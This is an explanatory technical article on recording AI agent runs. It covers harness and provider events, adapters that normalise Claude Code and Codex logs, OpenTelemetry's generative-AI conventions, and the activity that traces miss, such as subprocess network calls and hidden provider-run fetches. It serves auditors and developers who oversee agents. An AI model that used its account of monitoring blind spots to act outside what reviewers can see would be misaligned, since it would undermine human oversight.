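# Normalised provider events in agent traces, and the activity the traces miss

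## How an agent's run becomes a sequence of recorded events

An agent trace is a record of what an AI agent did during one run: which requests went to the language model, which tools ran, what came back, and in what order. Developers use traces to find faults, evaluators to score runs, and auditors to check whether an agent followed its operator's rules.

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results. The harness is the program that runs the loop. It sends requests to the model, executes tools and keeps the log. The model usually runs on the servers of a provider, the company or service that returns the model's output through an interface. The harness reaches some tools through a tool server, a separate program that may run on another machine. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. One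 run therefore involves programs that different organisations control, and the harness can log only what reaches it.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes much the same cycle for the Claude models. In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file, and the run goes as follows.

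1. The harness builds a request and sends it to the provider. The request holds instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far. Both sides can log it, though the harness's copy is not quite the text that the model reads: OpenAI's server decides how to order the opening parts and controls the content of the system message, which carries the most weight.
2. The provider runs the model and returns the output, often as a stream of small typed messages. One message may carry a few characters of text, another a finished item, another the end of the response. The harness can log every message that arrives. Only the provider can log what it does not send.
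3. The output may contain a tool request, with the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier for the call. Here the request is for a shell command that prints the README file. Nothing has run yet. In Anthropic's words, "the model never runs anything on its own", and the request is inert data until some program acts on it. Provider and harness can both log the request.
4. The harness executes the command on the user's machine, or passes the call to a tool server. The harness can log when the call began and ended, and a tool server can log what it did in between. The provider takes no part in this step and cannot log it.
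5. The tool's output returns to the harness, which labels it with the identifier from the tool request so that call and result stay paired. The harness can log the result.
6. The harness appends the tool request and the result to the conversation and sends a new request. The provider now receives the result for the first time and can log it, but only as text that the harness supplied. It has no independent evidence that the tool produced that text.

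The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool request. Bolin says an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that happens.

Each new request in Codex repeats the whole conversation up to that point, but when the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted so the harness can't read it. The last request of a run is therefore a poor log, and a harness that needs a lasting record has to write one during the run.

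All six steps describe a client-run tool, which the harness executes on the user's side. They also cover a call that the harness passes to a tool server, because the harness dispatches the call and receives the result. Anthropic states that tools its customers define and run themselves make up the vast majority of tool-use traffic.

A provider-run tool executes on the provider's servers during a model request, so the tool request, the execution and the return of the result all happen inside the provider. Anthropic offers web search, page fetching, code execution and a search over available tools in this form. The model can search, read what it found and search again several times before any response reaches the harness. Anthropic's response includes blocks that list what ran and what came back, and the harness can copy those blocks into its log. These entries record what the provider reported,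 whereas an entry about a shell command records something the harness ran itself.

This difference is not obvious from the list of tools that a harness sends with its request. Bolin shows a list from Codex that includes a local shell, a weather service behind an MCP server and the provider's web search. The shell and the weather service both have the type "function", although Codex runs the shell in a sandbox and leaves the MCP server to enforce its own limits.

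### Events, spans and traces

An event is one recorded occurrence, with a type, a time, an actor and some content. A provider event is one that the provider reports to the client, such as a piece of output, a tool request or a token count. A span records one operation, with its start, its end and a link to the operation that caused it. A trace is the ordered or linked set of events and spans for one run.

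These terms come from the monitoring of ordinary software, where a single click on a website may set off work on dozens of machines. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains a widely used standard for recording this work. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* uses a web browser to illustrate the difference between a span and an event. Loading a page is a span because it takes time, while the page becoming interactive is an event because it happens at a single moment. In an agent's run, running a shell script is a span, and a user's click on "approve" is an event.

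Identifiers link separate entries into one trace. Every span carries the trace's identifier, its own identifier and, unless it is the root, the identifier of its parent, the span that caused it. OpenTelemetry's worked example has three spans with the same trace identifier, named "hello", "hello-greetings" and "hello-salutations". The "hello" span is the root because it has no parent, and the other two are siblings because they both have it as their parent. A program can use these identifiers to rebuild the tree even if the three entries come from three different data centres.

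The example shows why identifiers are better than timestamps for building the tree. The printed end time of "hello-greetings" is four hours after that of the root span that contains it, presumably because of a typo, but the error doesn't affect the tree.

Records from two programs can be linked only if the calling program passes its identifiers to the program it calls, a practice OpenTelemetry calls context propagation. If the called program ignores those identifiers, its records may be accurate but cannot be linked to a known run.

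Agent tooling has adopted this model with little change. *A^2E* (2026), a system for auditing agents, places model calls and tool calls beneath a single span for the whole run, so that a reader can trace a tool result back to the model call that triggered it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which set out common names for such records, make the arguments and results of tool calls optional and advise against capturing prompts and outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. A trace can therefore correctly record that a database query ran but omit the query's text and result.

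### How a trace differs from a chat transcript

A chat transcript presents a run as a sequence of messages. It is easy to read and is enough for many purposes, but it poorly records anything that happens between messages.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of an agent that decides, at step 17 of a run, to open a support ticket. The harness logs that it has dispatched the call, and the ticket service creates ticket 8421, but the agent's process dies before it can store the result. The transcript that the system rebuilds after the restart may omit the call or show a request with no response. Nobody can tell from that transcript whether the ticket exists, and an agent that tries again may create a second one.

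A typed event stream records dispatch, external effect and stored result as separate kinds of entry. In the ticket case, it contains a dispatch but no stored result. If there is also an entry from the ticket service, that entry confirms the ticket. The stream narrows the uncertainty to the interval after the dispatch, and an operator can then look up the ticket, but it doesn't determine whether the agent should try again. Jarmak also keeps transcripts, but as views generated from the event stream.

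The evidence for typed events consists of demonstrations, and Jarmak acknowledges citing no controlled comparison with transcripts. Jarmak also warns that a typed trace can keep the ambiguity of a transcript. If the code around a tool logs the request but not the external effect, typing the events does not resolve that ambiguity.

The meaning of "transcript" varies between papers, which can mislead readers. In *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026), a proposal for logging coding agents, it means the session log that the agent's program writes to disk. *LEDGER* (2026), which builds audit graphs from agent sessions, uses the word for a Codex file that includes tool calls, tool results and lifecycle events as well as messages. Such files are close to traces as defined above.

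### What happened and what a recorder received

A run's activity is everything that happens during the run, on any machine. A recorder is a program that receives signs of some of that activity and writes events. Which activity becomes events depends first on where the recorder is placed.

*Tracing the Messy Middle* distinguishes two places where an agent's run can be recorded, a gateway and the session log on disk. The gateway is a proxy that the agent's model requests pass through, and it can log each request with the provider and model chosen. The session log records the run from the agent's side. When the agent reads a file on the user's machine, an entry appears in the session log immediately, but the gateway receives nothing until the next model request sends the file's content to the provider.

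The recorder's position also affects how many events it records. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, can attach to the provider's client library, where it logs logical calls, and to the lower-level network code, where it logs transport attempts. If a call fails twice and then succeeds, NovaFabric logs one event at the client library and three at the network code. The entries share a call identifier so that readers do not mistake retries for separate calls.

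Even a complete record of one type of event may not show what the agent was doing. *Tracing the Messy Middle* gives the example of a model request that used 10,000 input tokens (the units of text that models process). The token count would be the same whether the request was part of a successful code change, a loop of failed retries or an attempt that a policy blocked.

*ExecWeave* (2026), which combines agent traces with observations from the operating system, attributes the problem to the lack of an independent observer. A developer can put almost any fact into a span, but if a tool has no code that emits spans, or if its span records only what the tool was going to do, the trace does not establish that the effect occurred. The operating system can also record a file write that has no corresponding span.

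An event may be missing from a trace because the action didn't happen, or because it happened where the recorder received nothing. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026), a study of failures in multi-agent systems, deals with this by attaching a capture manifest to every trace. The manifest shows which channels the recorder covered and whether the log was cut short, and missing values stay marked as unknown.

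### A constructed example

In this invented example, a company's purchasing agent checks a supplier and emails a summary to a manager. The run consists of ten actions, not counting the requests to the model, which the harness routinely logs.

| Action | Who performed it | Recorded or not |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the supplier's contract from a file | Harness | Recorded |
| 2. Query the order database | Tool server, at the harness's request | Recorded |
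| 3. Run a shell script that checks the supplier's details | Harness | Recorded |
| 4. Network request to a company register | The shell script | Not recorded |
| 5. Network request to a credit-rating service | The shell script | Not recorded |
| 6. Web search for the supplier's name | Provider | Recorded, without results |
| 7. Web search for news about the supplier | Provider | Recorded, without results |
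| 8. Fetch of a news page | Provider | Not recorded |
| 9. Approval of the email | The user | Recorded |
| 10. Sending of the email | Harness | Recorded |

The harness records seven of the ten. With parent links, its trace looks like this:

```
id  operation               parent
01  run                     none
02    model request 1       01
03      read file           02
04      query database      02
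05    model request 2       01
06      run shell script    05
07    model request 3       01
08      web search          07    (provider's report)
09      web search          07    (provider's report)
10      send email          07    (event: user approves)
11    model request 4       01
```

The approval happens at a single moment, so it appears as an event on the email's span. Model request 4 sends the email's result back to the model, which ends the run with a short message.

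The two network requests are missing from the trace because the harness logs the script from outside. The harness started a process, waited, and collected whatever the process printed. *LEDGER* lists six types of event that its Codex configuration records, including one before a tool call and one after it. Such entries mark the start and end of the script but don't record the connections it opened in between. If the script had accepted the trace identifiers and logged its own requests, those requests would appear under entry 06.

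The page fetch goes unrecorded for another reason. It is a hidden step, something the provider does for a request without reporting it to the client. No change to the harness's logging code would recover it, because the harness received nothing about it. The example assumes a provider that reports less than Anthropic, whose documentation describes blocks for both searches and page fetches, with their results.

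The approval entry in the table needs some care from whoever writes the harness, because *LEDGER*'s six types include one for a permission request but none named for the user's answer. If the harness logged only the request, a reader would have to infer consent from the email having been sent. In the example, the harness records the answer as a separate event, with the time and the user's name.

A reviewer can use this trace to confirm that a named person approved the email before it was sent, but not to find out what the summary was based on. The search results are missing, and there is no entry for the news page, which may have supplied the decisive sentence. Nothing in the trace shows that it is incomplete. Its coverage, the share of actions it records, is seven in ten, but calculating that requires the full list of actions, which the harness does not have in a real run.

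## Putting events from different providers into one format

Suppose the company in the example runs its purchasing agent on Codex one month and on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the next. Its reviewers then have two logs of similar work that differ in tool names, layout and how they count tokens. The reviewers need both logs in one format to compare the runs or check them against the same rule. A normalised event is an event that a program has translated from a provider's format into a common one. An adapter is the code that does this translation for one provider or harness.

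An adapter can rename a field, compute a value the provider never reported, merge two values into one, or drop a detail because the common format has no place for it. A reader who has only the normalised events usually can't tell which of these happened.

### How logs of similar work differ

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected session logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work over roughly eight months. The collection contains 4,265 sessions and 432,510 tool calls, 142,388 of them from Claude Code and 290,122 from Codex. The study was designed to show what load these agents put on the servers that run the models, so its common format keeps the information relevant to speed and cost.

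Both programs log every session by default, and the logs contain the same kinds of event: session metadata, user messages, encrypted reasoning, output text, tool calls and tool results. Every event has a timestamp, and every model request has token counts. The logs differ in event structure, token accounting and the timing of tools. Zhu and colleagues translate both logs into a table with one row per step, where a step is one model request and the tool calls it produces.

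Token counts are the easiest to get wrong. Providers cache the part of a conversation they have already processed so that they don't have to process it again for the next request. Zhu and colleagues divide each step's input into prefix tokens P, which the provider read from the cache, and append tokens A, which it had to process. They compute these as follows.

```
Claude Code   P = cache_read_input_tokens
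              A = input_tokens + cache_creation_input_tokens

Codex         P = cached_input_tokens
              A = input_tokens_total - cached_input_tokens
```

Claude Code's "input_tokens" excludes cached tokens, while the total in Codex includes them. A step in TraceLab has a median of about 119,000 prefix tokens and 875 append tokens. For a step of that size, the Codex total is 119,875, but the Claude Code field can be at most 875. An adapter that copied both into one "input tokens" column would make the Codex step look at least 137 times as large. Adding the cached tokens to both would correct the Claude Code figure but count them twice for Codex, raising its total to 238,875.

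Codex reports how long each tool call took, but Claude Code does not, so Zhu and colleagues subtract the call's timestamp from the result's timestamp. The difference may include time spent waiting for the user's approval as well as the tool's running time. A few long waits could distort a total, since calls of more than a minute make up 4 per cent of all calls but 85 per cent of all tool time.

The tool names don't match either. Most calls in Claude Code go to Bash, Read and Edit, while most in Codex go to exec_command, write_stdin and apply_patch. None of these Codex tools is a counterpart to Read, and in Bolin's example Codex read a file by running a shell command. A reviewer who counted file reads by tool name would therefore find many in the Claude Code log and few in the Codex log. For the same reason, the number of tool calls is a poor measure of how much work each agent did.

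Using one row per step also obscures or omits some user messages. If a user writes a message while the agent is still working, the harness delivers it with the next tool result, and Zhu and colleagues count the step as one that a tool began. A message that leads to no further model request, as a final "stop, don't send that" could, belongs to no step. Omitting it doesn't affect a study of server load, because no server did any work in response, but it could be the most important event of the session in a review of whether the agent obeyed its user.

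The event stream of GitHub Copilot CLI, another coding agent, contains no token counts. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) needed these counts to test a controller that reduces the cost of coding agents, so it took them, along with the list of available tools, from Copilot CLI's debug log. Its common format holds tool names, arguments, tool outputs, model outputs, token usage and grades, and the controller reads nothing else. An auditor might also need to know that a Copilot record combines two files, since developers write debug logs for their own use and may change them without notice.

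A record can also combine two processes. When the controller redirects a stuck agent, it stops the program, restarts it with a new prompt, and adds the token usage of both runs into one figure for the task.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

A research team can write adapters for its own study, but companies that buy monitoring software need a format that many products share. According to Greptime (2026), a software vendor, OpenTelemetry formed a working group for generative AI in April 2024. The group's work first covered calls to language models and later expanded to agents, tool servers and content capture.

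OpenTelemetry defines an inference span for calling a model and a tool span for running a tool. It also defines spans for retrieval, which is a search in a document store, and for embeddings, which turn text into numbers that a program can compare. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents, and separate conventions cover tool servers.

Each field is required, conditionally required, recommended or opt-in. An inference span must name the operation and the provider. It must also give the requested model if the recorder has it, and the type of error if the call failed. The responding model, the token counts and the reason the model stopped are recommended, and the messages are opt-in.

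The rules for a tool span are looser still. If the call succeeded, OpenTelemetry requires only the operation field, "execute_tool". It recommends recording the tool's name, the call's identifier and the tool's type, which can help to separate client-run tools from others. The arguments and the result are optional. A span can therefore satisfy the conventions while recording little more than that some tool ran between two points in time.

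#### Models and providers

An inference span has one field for the model that the client requested and another for the model that generated the response. OpenTelemetry's example values are "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613", which look like a general name and a particular version of it. By comparing the two fields, a reader can notice a substitution that the provider reports, but not if an adapter merges them into a single "model" field. The name of the responding model normally comes from the provider's own response, so it is not an independent check of which model ran.

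OpenTelemetry requires the provider's name, but the value reflects only the recorder's "best knowledge" and may differ from the actual provider. Many services accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a program can use OpenAI's client library to reach another company's model. Recording code inside that library may be unable to detect this.

The same field also indicates which provider-specific names software should expect in the span. For instance, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* override parts of the general conventions and require the value "openai". That value may establish the record's format but not who ran the model. OpenTelemetry suggests using the two model names and the server's address as further evidence. A recorder may write "gcp.gen_ai" if the specific Google service is unknown, but the list of standard values has no equivalent for an unknown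 provider.

#### Content

The conventions leave out prompts and outputs by default. A developer who wants them can put them on the spans, or store them elsewhere and put references on the spans. OpenTelemetry recommends external storage for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data.

Even with capture switched on, the recorded text may differ from what the model received. OpenTelemetry allows recorders to truncate messages and companies to install code that alters messages before they are recorded. Such code is useful for removing personal data, but anyone who reads the trace later needs to know that it ran.

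Without the result of a tool call, a reader knows only that the agent attempted it. Li and colleagues describe a mild case of mistaking an attempt for a success. Their controller studies finished runs and writes short notes to help later ones. One note recommended pytest, a program for running tests, and the controller treated the note as confirmed whenever the pytest command appeared in a log. But all 57 runs that tried the command failed because pytest wasn't installed. Since the controller counted the early failures as confirmations, it gave the note to an agent and withdrew it only after an error message contradicted it. A better rule could have avoided the mistake by checking the outputs in the log, but this would be impossible with a trace recorded with content capture switched off.

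#### Status

In the edition of OpenTelemetry's conventions that preceded their move to a new repository, every field specific to generative AI on the spans for model and tool calls has the status "Development", the lowest of three levels. The stable fields on those spans are the error type, the server address and the port, which belong to the general conventions. OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, writes that the conventions' stability varies by section, but these markings give little support to that for model and tool calls.

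OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* directs readers to the new repository and says the old page is no longer maintained. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the repository still marks the conventions as Development, with no official release as of 21 August. TrueFoundry, which published the article on its site, sells a product that exports traces in this format, so it had a commercial reason to present the conventions as more finished than they are. The article still warns that two teams can both produce valid OpenTelemetry data and disagree about what a model call means.

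Old names also remain in use. OpenTelemetry told developers whose recorders followed version 1.36.0 or earlier to keep their existing version as the default and offer the newest one through a setting. So two up-to-date recorders can give the same field different names, and a search for one name will miss the records that use the other.

### Formats for judging an agent's conduct

A system's maintainer wants to know which operation was slow or failed, but anyone judging an agent's conduct also has to know who acted and on what.

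Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit, a framework that checks whether agents stay within their permissions throughout a run. They describe the system under test as a set of six parts:

H = (A, T, R, Π, Φ, Σ)

A contains the acting components, T the tools they can call, and R the resources, such as files and records. The permission policy Π determines which component may use which tools and resources. The information-flow policy Φ limits what one component may pass to another, and the protocol Σ governs how components delegate, confirm and verify work. Given a goal, the system produces a final output and a trajectory, the observable sequence of actions.

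An auditor needs a record of the component, tool and resource to check a tool call against Π, and of the sender, recipient and content to check a message against Φ. HarnessAudit therefore logs every tool call, resource access, message between components and change of state, and takes snapshots of the environment before and after the run.

The actor's identity is essential because permissions depend on roles. Tasks in the benchmark average 4.6 components and 55.2 entries that relate a role to a tool, and 27.9 of those entries concern forbidden tools. The same database query can be allowed for one component and a violation for another. The actor's identity is easy to lose in OpenTelemetry's format. Its *Gen AI* register of field names includes an agent's name and identifier, but the list of fields for a tool span has neither. A reader has to follow the parent links up to the agent's span, and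 if a link is missing, the trace may not identify the actor.

Liu and colleagues gather their evidence from channels that the agents cannot manipulate, and they keep the rules hidden until the run is over. They can do this because they build the environment, including mock services that they can log from the inside. An adapter that translates an ordinary provider log has no access to logs from inside the services. It can fill in a "resource accessed" field only by interpreting the tool's arguments, and in the purchasing example the two network requests would not be visible in the shell script's arguments.

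He, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ProcCtrlBench*, work with logs that coding agents already produce. They look for eleven kinds of defect, such as needless repetition, in runs of Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Qoder. A deterministic mapping Ψ turns each raw log L into an ordered sequence of events T, and each event has seven fields:

e = (t, m, u, v, o, c, d)

The right-hand column below applies the fields to the supplier check from the purchasing example.

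| Field | Content | Supplier check |
|---|---|---|
| t | Type of event | Tool call |
| m | Text | The model's remark before the call |
| u | Tool invocation | Run the script for supplier 4471 |
| v | Tool's return, or the result of a validation | "Supplier active" |
| o | Operation observable from outside | A process starts on the user's machine |
| c | State of the context | The conversation so far |
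| d | Parent step, branch, workflow unit or agent | Model request 2 |

Since Ψ is deterministic, anyone with the log and the code can reproduce the same events, but they can't necessarily recover the log from the events. He and colleagues extract the evidence for defect j as x_j = φ_j(T) and compute a score s_j = f_j(x_j), so the score depends on the log only through T. If two logs L and L′ have the same translation, Ψ(L) = Ψ(L′), then every defect receives the same score in both, however the logs differ.

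Time is a plausible example, because none of the seven fields is for it. If two runs make the same calls in the same order, one in a minute and the other overnight, their normalised sequences will be identical unless the adapter writes the times into another field, such as the text.

Lost links can produce false findings as well. One of the eleven defects is the "dead step", a call whose result affects nothing that follows. If an adapter drops the link between a result and the later step that used it, a useful call will look like a dead step.

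It is hard to tell how much such losses matter in practice. On 200 annotated cases, He and colleagues report an F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.85 for duplicate steps, but only 0.53 for tools that the model has trouble finding and using. They note that traces reveal some defects only partially. But their human annotators also agreed less about the tool defect, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.47 against 0.77, so it may be harder to define. None of the study's four research questions concerns the loss that Ψ itself causes.

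### One tool call from two logs

In this constructed example, the purchasing agent runs the supplier check once in Claude Code and once in Codex. The tool and token field names follow Zhu and colleagues. The other names are simplified, and all values are invented.

```
Claude Code
  type                          tool_use
  id                            toolu_07
  name                          Bash
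  input                         {"command": "./check_supplier.sh 4471"}
  time of call                  10:04:12.0
  time of result                10:04:19.5
  input_tokens                  75
  cache_creation_input_tokens   800
  cache_read_input_tokens       119000
  output_tokens                 214

Codex
  type                          function_call
  call_id                       call_31
  name                          exec_command
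  arguments                     "{\"cmd\": \"./check_supplier.sh 4471\"}"
  execution time                7.1 s
  input_tokens_total            119875
  cached_input_tokens           119000
  output_tokens                 214
  reasoning_output_tokens       120
```

The adapter in the example produces events with OpenTelemetry's fields, plus a duration. Its author also chose to give the two shell tools a common name, which is not part of the conventions.

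| Normalised field | Claude Code | Codex | What the adapter did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | execute_tool | execute_tool | Merged the request and its result into one span |
| Call identifier | toolu_07 | call_31 | Renamed the field |
| Tool name | shell | shell | Merged two tools under one name |
| Arguments | command: ./check_supplier.sh 4471 | command: ./check_supplier.sh 4471 | Codex: parsed the string, renamed "cmd", lost the exact string |
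| Duration | 7.5 s | 7.1 s | Claude Code: computed. Codex: renamed |
| Input tokens | 119,875 | 119,875 | Claude Code: computed as a sum. Codex: renamed |
| Tokens read from cache | 119,000 | 119,000 | Renamed the field |
| Tokens written to cache | 800 | Unknown | Claude Code: renamed. Codex: no value in the log |
| Output tokens | 214 | 214 | Copied |
| Reasoning tokens | No field | No field | Codex: lost. Claude Code: no value in the log |

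The two events now look almost identical, which is useful for counting shell commands across both agents. The remaining difference in duration is misleading. The script may have run more slowly in Claude Code, or the extra 0.4 seconds may be a delay before it started. A reader would consider the second explanation only if they knew how the adapter obtained each duration.

An adapter can merge a request and its result only if the log contains both. In Jarmak's support-ticket case, the log had a dispatched call but no result. An adapter that always produces a complete span would have to invent an end time or drop the call. An adapter should instead record the request and leave the outcome unspecified.

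The token counts belong to the model request, although the table lists them with the shell command. Steps in TraceLab contain 1.2 tool calls on average, so some requests produce more than one call. If the adapter attached the full counts to every call, adding them up would count those requests' tokens more than once.

Other target formats would lose different information. In TraceLab's format, both events would have 119,000 prefix tokens, 875 append tokens and 214 output tokens. The adapter would have added Claude Code's 75 and 800 together, and nobody could recover them from the sum. Estimates that include Claude's charges for writing to the cache, such as Zhu and colleagues' estimate, need the separate figures. OpenTelemetry's format keeps them separate but, in the edition described above, has no field for reasoning tokens, so the Codex event would no longer show that 120 of its 214 output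 tokens were reasoning.

### What a careful adapter keeps

Most of these losses are reversible if the adapter stores the raw payload, the record exactly as the provider or harness delivered it. A reviewer can then recover the original argument string, the timestamps and the reasoning tokens. Raw payloads take up space and often contain personal data, so a reasonable compromise is to store them separately, with tighter access and a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry permits this, but the edition before the move did not define a common form for the references.

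To protect the developers' privacy, Zhu and colleagues replaced the text of user messages, tool inputs and tool outputs in the released data with character counts. Outsiders can still analyse token use and timing, but they cannot compare a translated tool call with its original payload.

Raw payloads also help when a new release of a harness introduces an event type that the adapter doesn't recognise. If the adapter drops the event, the trace loses an action that the harness had recorded. If it stores the event as "unrecognised" together with the payload, a later version of the adapter can translate it.

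One reason for an adapter to write its own version into every event is to make its mistakes easier to repair. Suppose one version applies the Claude Code formula to Codex and records 238,875 input tokens instead of 119,875. Once someone notices the mistake, a developer can use the version number to find the affected events and run their stored payloads through a corrected adapter. Without the payloads, the developer could fix future events but might be unable to repair old ones.

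Each event should also record the versions of the harness and the common format. In tests by Li and colleagues, Codex 0.153.1 accepted the configuration for a hook, code meant to run before each tool call, but did not run the hook. A recorder that relied on such a hook would have logged nothing. The version number would help an investigator find this explanation rather than conclude that the agent had called no tools.

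The adapter should also state the origin of each field. For the Codex event in the example, the entries might look like this.

```
field             value      origin
tool name         shell      translated from "exec_command"
duration          7.1 s      copied from "execution time"
input tokens      119875     copied from "input_tokens_total"
provider name     openai     inferred from the client library
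cache writes      unknown    absent from the log
```

With these entries, a reader can see that the provider's name is inferred and that the duration is the harness's own figure. For Claude Code, the entry for duration would instead be "computed from two timestamps". A Copilot record would list the debug log as the source of its token counts. Keeping the origin of every field makes events larger, but most origins are the same for all events of one type, so an adapter can store those origins once per version and list only the exceptions.

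The last entry in the example depends on the difference between "unknown" and "none". "None" means that the source reported an absence, such as zero tokens or an empty result, while "unknown" means that the adapter has no information. An empty field can mean either. For example, OpenTelemetry's field for a tool's result applies only if the tool succeeded and returned something. If the field is empty, the tool may have failed or returned nothing, or content capture may have been off in the recorder. The adapter should record the reason where it can, and a capture manifest can record it for a whole run.

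Programs that process the events must also distinguish missing values from zeros. If a program treated the token counts missing from Copilot's event stream as zeros, every Copilot run would appear to be free. TraceLab's summary avoids this mistake with reasoning tokens. It lists 36.8 million for Codex, marks the Claude Code figure as not reported, and leaves the total blank. Claude Code's 96.9 million output tokens include any reasoning tokens, so the logs show only that the combined total is between 36.8 million and 133.7 million.

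## Tool calls that the provider runs on its own servers

When a provider runs a tool on its own servers, the harness receives only what the provider puts in its response, so even a careful adapter can preserve no more than that. The response may contain the whole exchange, a list of calls without results, or only the answer, often depending on a setting in the request.

### Several tool calls inside one request

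Suppose the purchasing agent needs to check whether a supplier has been in the news, and its harness has enabled web search. Anthropic's *Server tools* and *Web search tool* describe what happens next.

1. The harness sends a request with web search in the list of tools. It can add limits, such as a maximum number of searches or a list of permitted domains.
2. The model writes a search call with a query. Anthropic gives the call an identifier that starts with "srvtoolu_", so that programs can tell it from a client-run call.
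3. Anthropic's servers run the search and pass the results to the model. The harness does nothing.
4. The model reads the results and either searches again or writes its answer.
5. The response reaches the harness with the answer, the search calls and a result block for each call. Every result block carries the identifier of its call.

A harness receives a shell command before running it, so it can refuse the command, ask the user about it, or log it before it has any effect. With a provider-run search, the query has normally gone out by the time the harness could block it. A harness that streams the response may see the call while the request is still running, but the provider doesn't wait for the harness's approval.

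The harness therefore controls these calls mostly through limits it sets beforehand. OpenAI accepts a list of up to 100 permitted domains for web search, and xAI accepts up to five, according to the *Web Search* page of its Grok documentation. These lists also help a reviewer, because if a request permitted three domains and the provider enforced the list, the model can't have fetched a page from a fourth, even if the response omits every fetch. This makes it worth logging each tool's full definition, not only its name.

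A limit on turns is less informative. xAI's *Tool Usage Details* defines a turn as one pass through the provider's loop, and the model may call several tools in parallel during a pass. So a limit of three turns can allow many more than three calls.

For these requests, xAI adds up the input tokens of every pass, and each pass includes the whole conversation so far. If the model reads 10,000 tokens in the first pass, 14,000 in the second and 19,000 in the third, xAI reports 43,000 input tokens, although the model never read more than 19,000 at once. If an adapter records that total under a single model request, the trace shows the correct amount of processing but overstates the length of the conversation.

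OpenAI's *MCP servers* describes a different arrangement for remote tool servers, which third parties may operate. By default, OpenAI returns an approval request with the tool's name and arguments before it sends any data to such a server. It makes the call only after the harness approves it in a new request. The trace can then show that the harness knew about the call before it ran, as with a client-run tool. Developers can switch off approval for a whole server or for particular tools.

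xAI accepts requests in OpenAI's format, but according to xAI's *Remote MCP Tools*, last updated in March 2026, it does not support the approval setting. A company that moves its agent from OpenAI to xAI may lose this checkpoint even if the rest of its code barely changes.

### Results that arrive in a later response

Anthropic normally returns a call and its result together, with two exceptions. One is that Anthropic may pause a long turn and return what it has so far, with "pause_turn" as the stop reason. This response can end with a tool call that has not run yet. The harness sends the response back unchanged to continue the turn.

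The second exception occurs when the model requests a provider-run tool and a client-run tool in parallel. Anthropic then returns both calls without running its own tool and waits for the harness to run the other one. The stop reason is "tool_use", as it is for an ordinary client-run call, so the missing result is the only sign that a provider-run call is still pending. Once the harness sends its result, Anthropic runs its own tool and puts the result at the start of the next response, without repeating the call.

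In this constructed example, the model asks for a page fetch and a shell command in parallel. All times are invented.

```
10:00:02  response 1   page fetch requested      srvtoolu_01
10:00:02  response 1   shell command requested   toolu_02
10:00:03  harness      asks user to approve command
10:01:30  harness      command finished          toolu_02
10:01:31  request 2    sent to Anthropic
10:01:34  response 2   page fetch result         srvtoolu_01
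```

An adapter that pairs calls with results only within each response would record a fetch without a result and then a result without a fetch. Matching by identifier solves that problem, but an adapter that also subtracts the timestamps would give the fetch a duration of 92 seconds. The fetch took at most three seconds, and the user spent most of the remaining time deciding.

Suppose the user stops the run at 10:00:30. The log ends with a fetch request and no result. In Jarmak's support-ticket case, a missing result left it unclear whether the action had occurred. Here, the fetch did not run, because under Anthropic's rules it runs only after the second request arrives. With code execution, part of the code may already have run, because Anthropic states that it "resumes" paused code. An adapter that drops the reason for stopping makes it harder to tell these cases apart.

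### What each provider returns

A tool's name doesn't reliably show who runs it. Anthropic defines the format of a Bash tool, but the harness executes it. Google's *Using Tools with Gemini API* lists computer use next to code execution but marks computer use as client-side. A reviewer has to establish where each tool runs before asking what the provider reports about it.

xAI's *Streaming & Synchronous Requests* explains that xAI leaves out tool outputs by default because they can be large, and lists the settings that restore them. OpenAI has similar settings for the output of code and for the full list of web sources. Google returns a list of steps through its Interactions API, which Google's *Gemini Interactions API* recommends for new projects. In an example from Google's *組み込みツールと関数呼び出しを組み合わせる*, a guide to combining built-in tools with a developer's own functions, the steps contain both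 search results and a request for a client-run weather function.

The table compares the four providers. "Arguments" are the query, address or code that the model supplied. "Intermediate steps" are actions between the call and its result, such as opening a page during a search. "On request" means that the harness has to request the information in advance. "Not stated" means that the provider's guide to the tool does not cover the point, while "not checked" means that the table has no information on it. The last column gives the date of the documentation.

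| Provider and tool | Call | Arguments | Result | Intermediate steps | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: web search, Responses API | Yes | Usually | Cited addresses; all addresses on request; page text not stated | Page openings and searches within pages | Nov 2026 |
| OpenAI: web search, Chat Completions | No | No | Cited addresses only | No | Nov 2026 |
| OpenAI: page fetch, as part of web search | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Searches within the page | Nov 2026 |
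| OpenAI: code execution | Yes | Not checked | On request | Not checked | 2026 |
| OpenAI: remote tool server | Yes, before it runs by default | Yes | Yes | List of tools; server's own steps not stated | Sept 2026 |
| Anthropic: web search | Yes | Yes | Addresses and titles; page text encrypted | Searches made by filtering code, unless switched off | Nov 2026 |
| Anthropic: page fetch | Yes | Yes | Full text in the documented example | Not checked | Nov 2026 |
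| Anthropic: code execution | Yes | Yes | Yes, but contents not checked | Searches made by the code, unless switched off | Nov 2026 |
| Anthropic: remote tool server | Yes | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Nov 2026 |
| Google: web search | Not checked | Not checked | Yes, but contents not checked | Not checked | 2026 |
| Google: page fetch, code execution, remote tool server | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
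| xAI: web search | Yes | Yes | On request | Page openings, as separate calls | Oct 2026 |
| xAI: page fetch, as part of web search | Yes | Yes | On request | Not stated | Oct 2026 |
| xAI: code execution | Yes | Yes | On request | Not stated | Oct 2026 |
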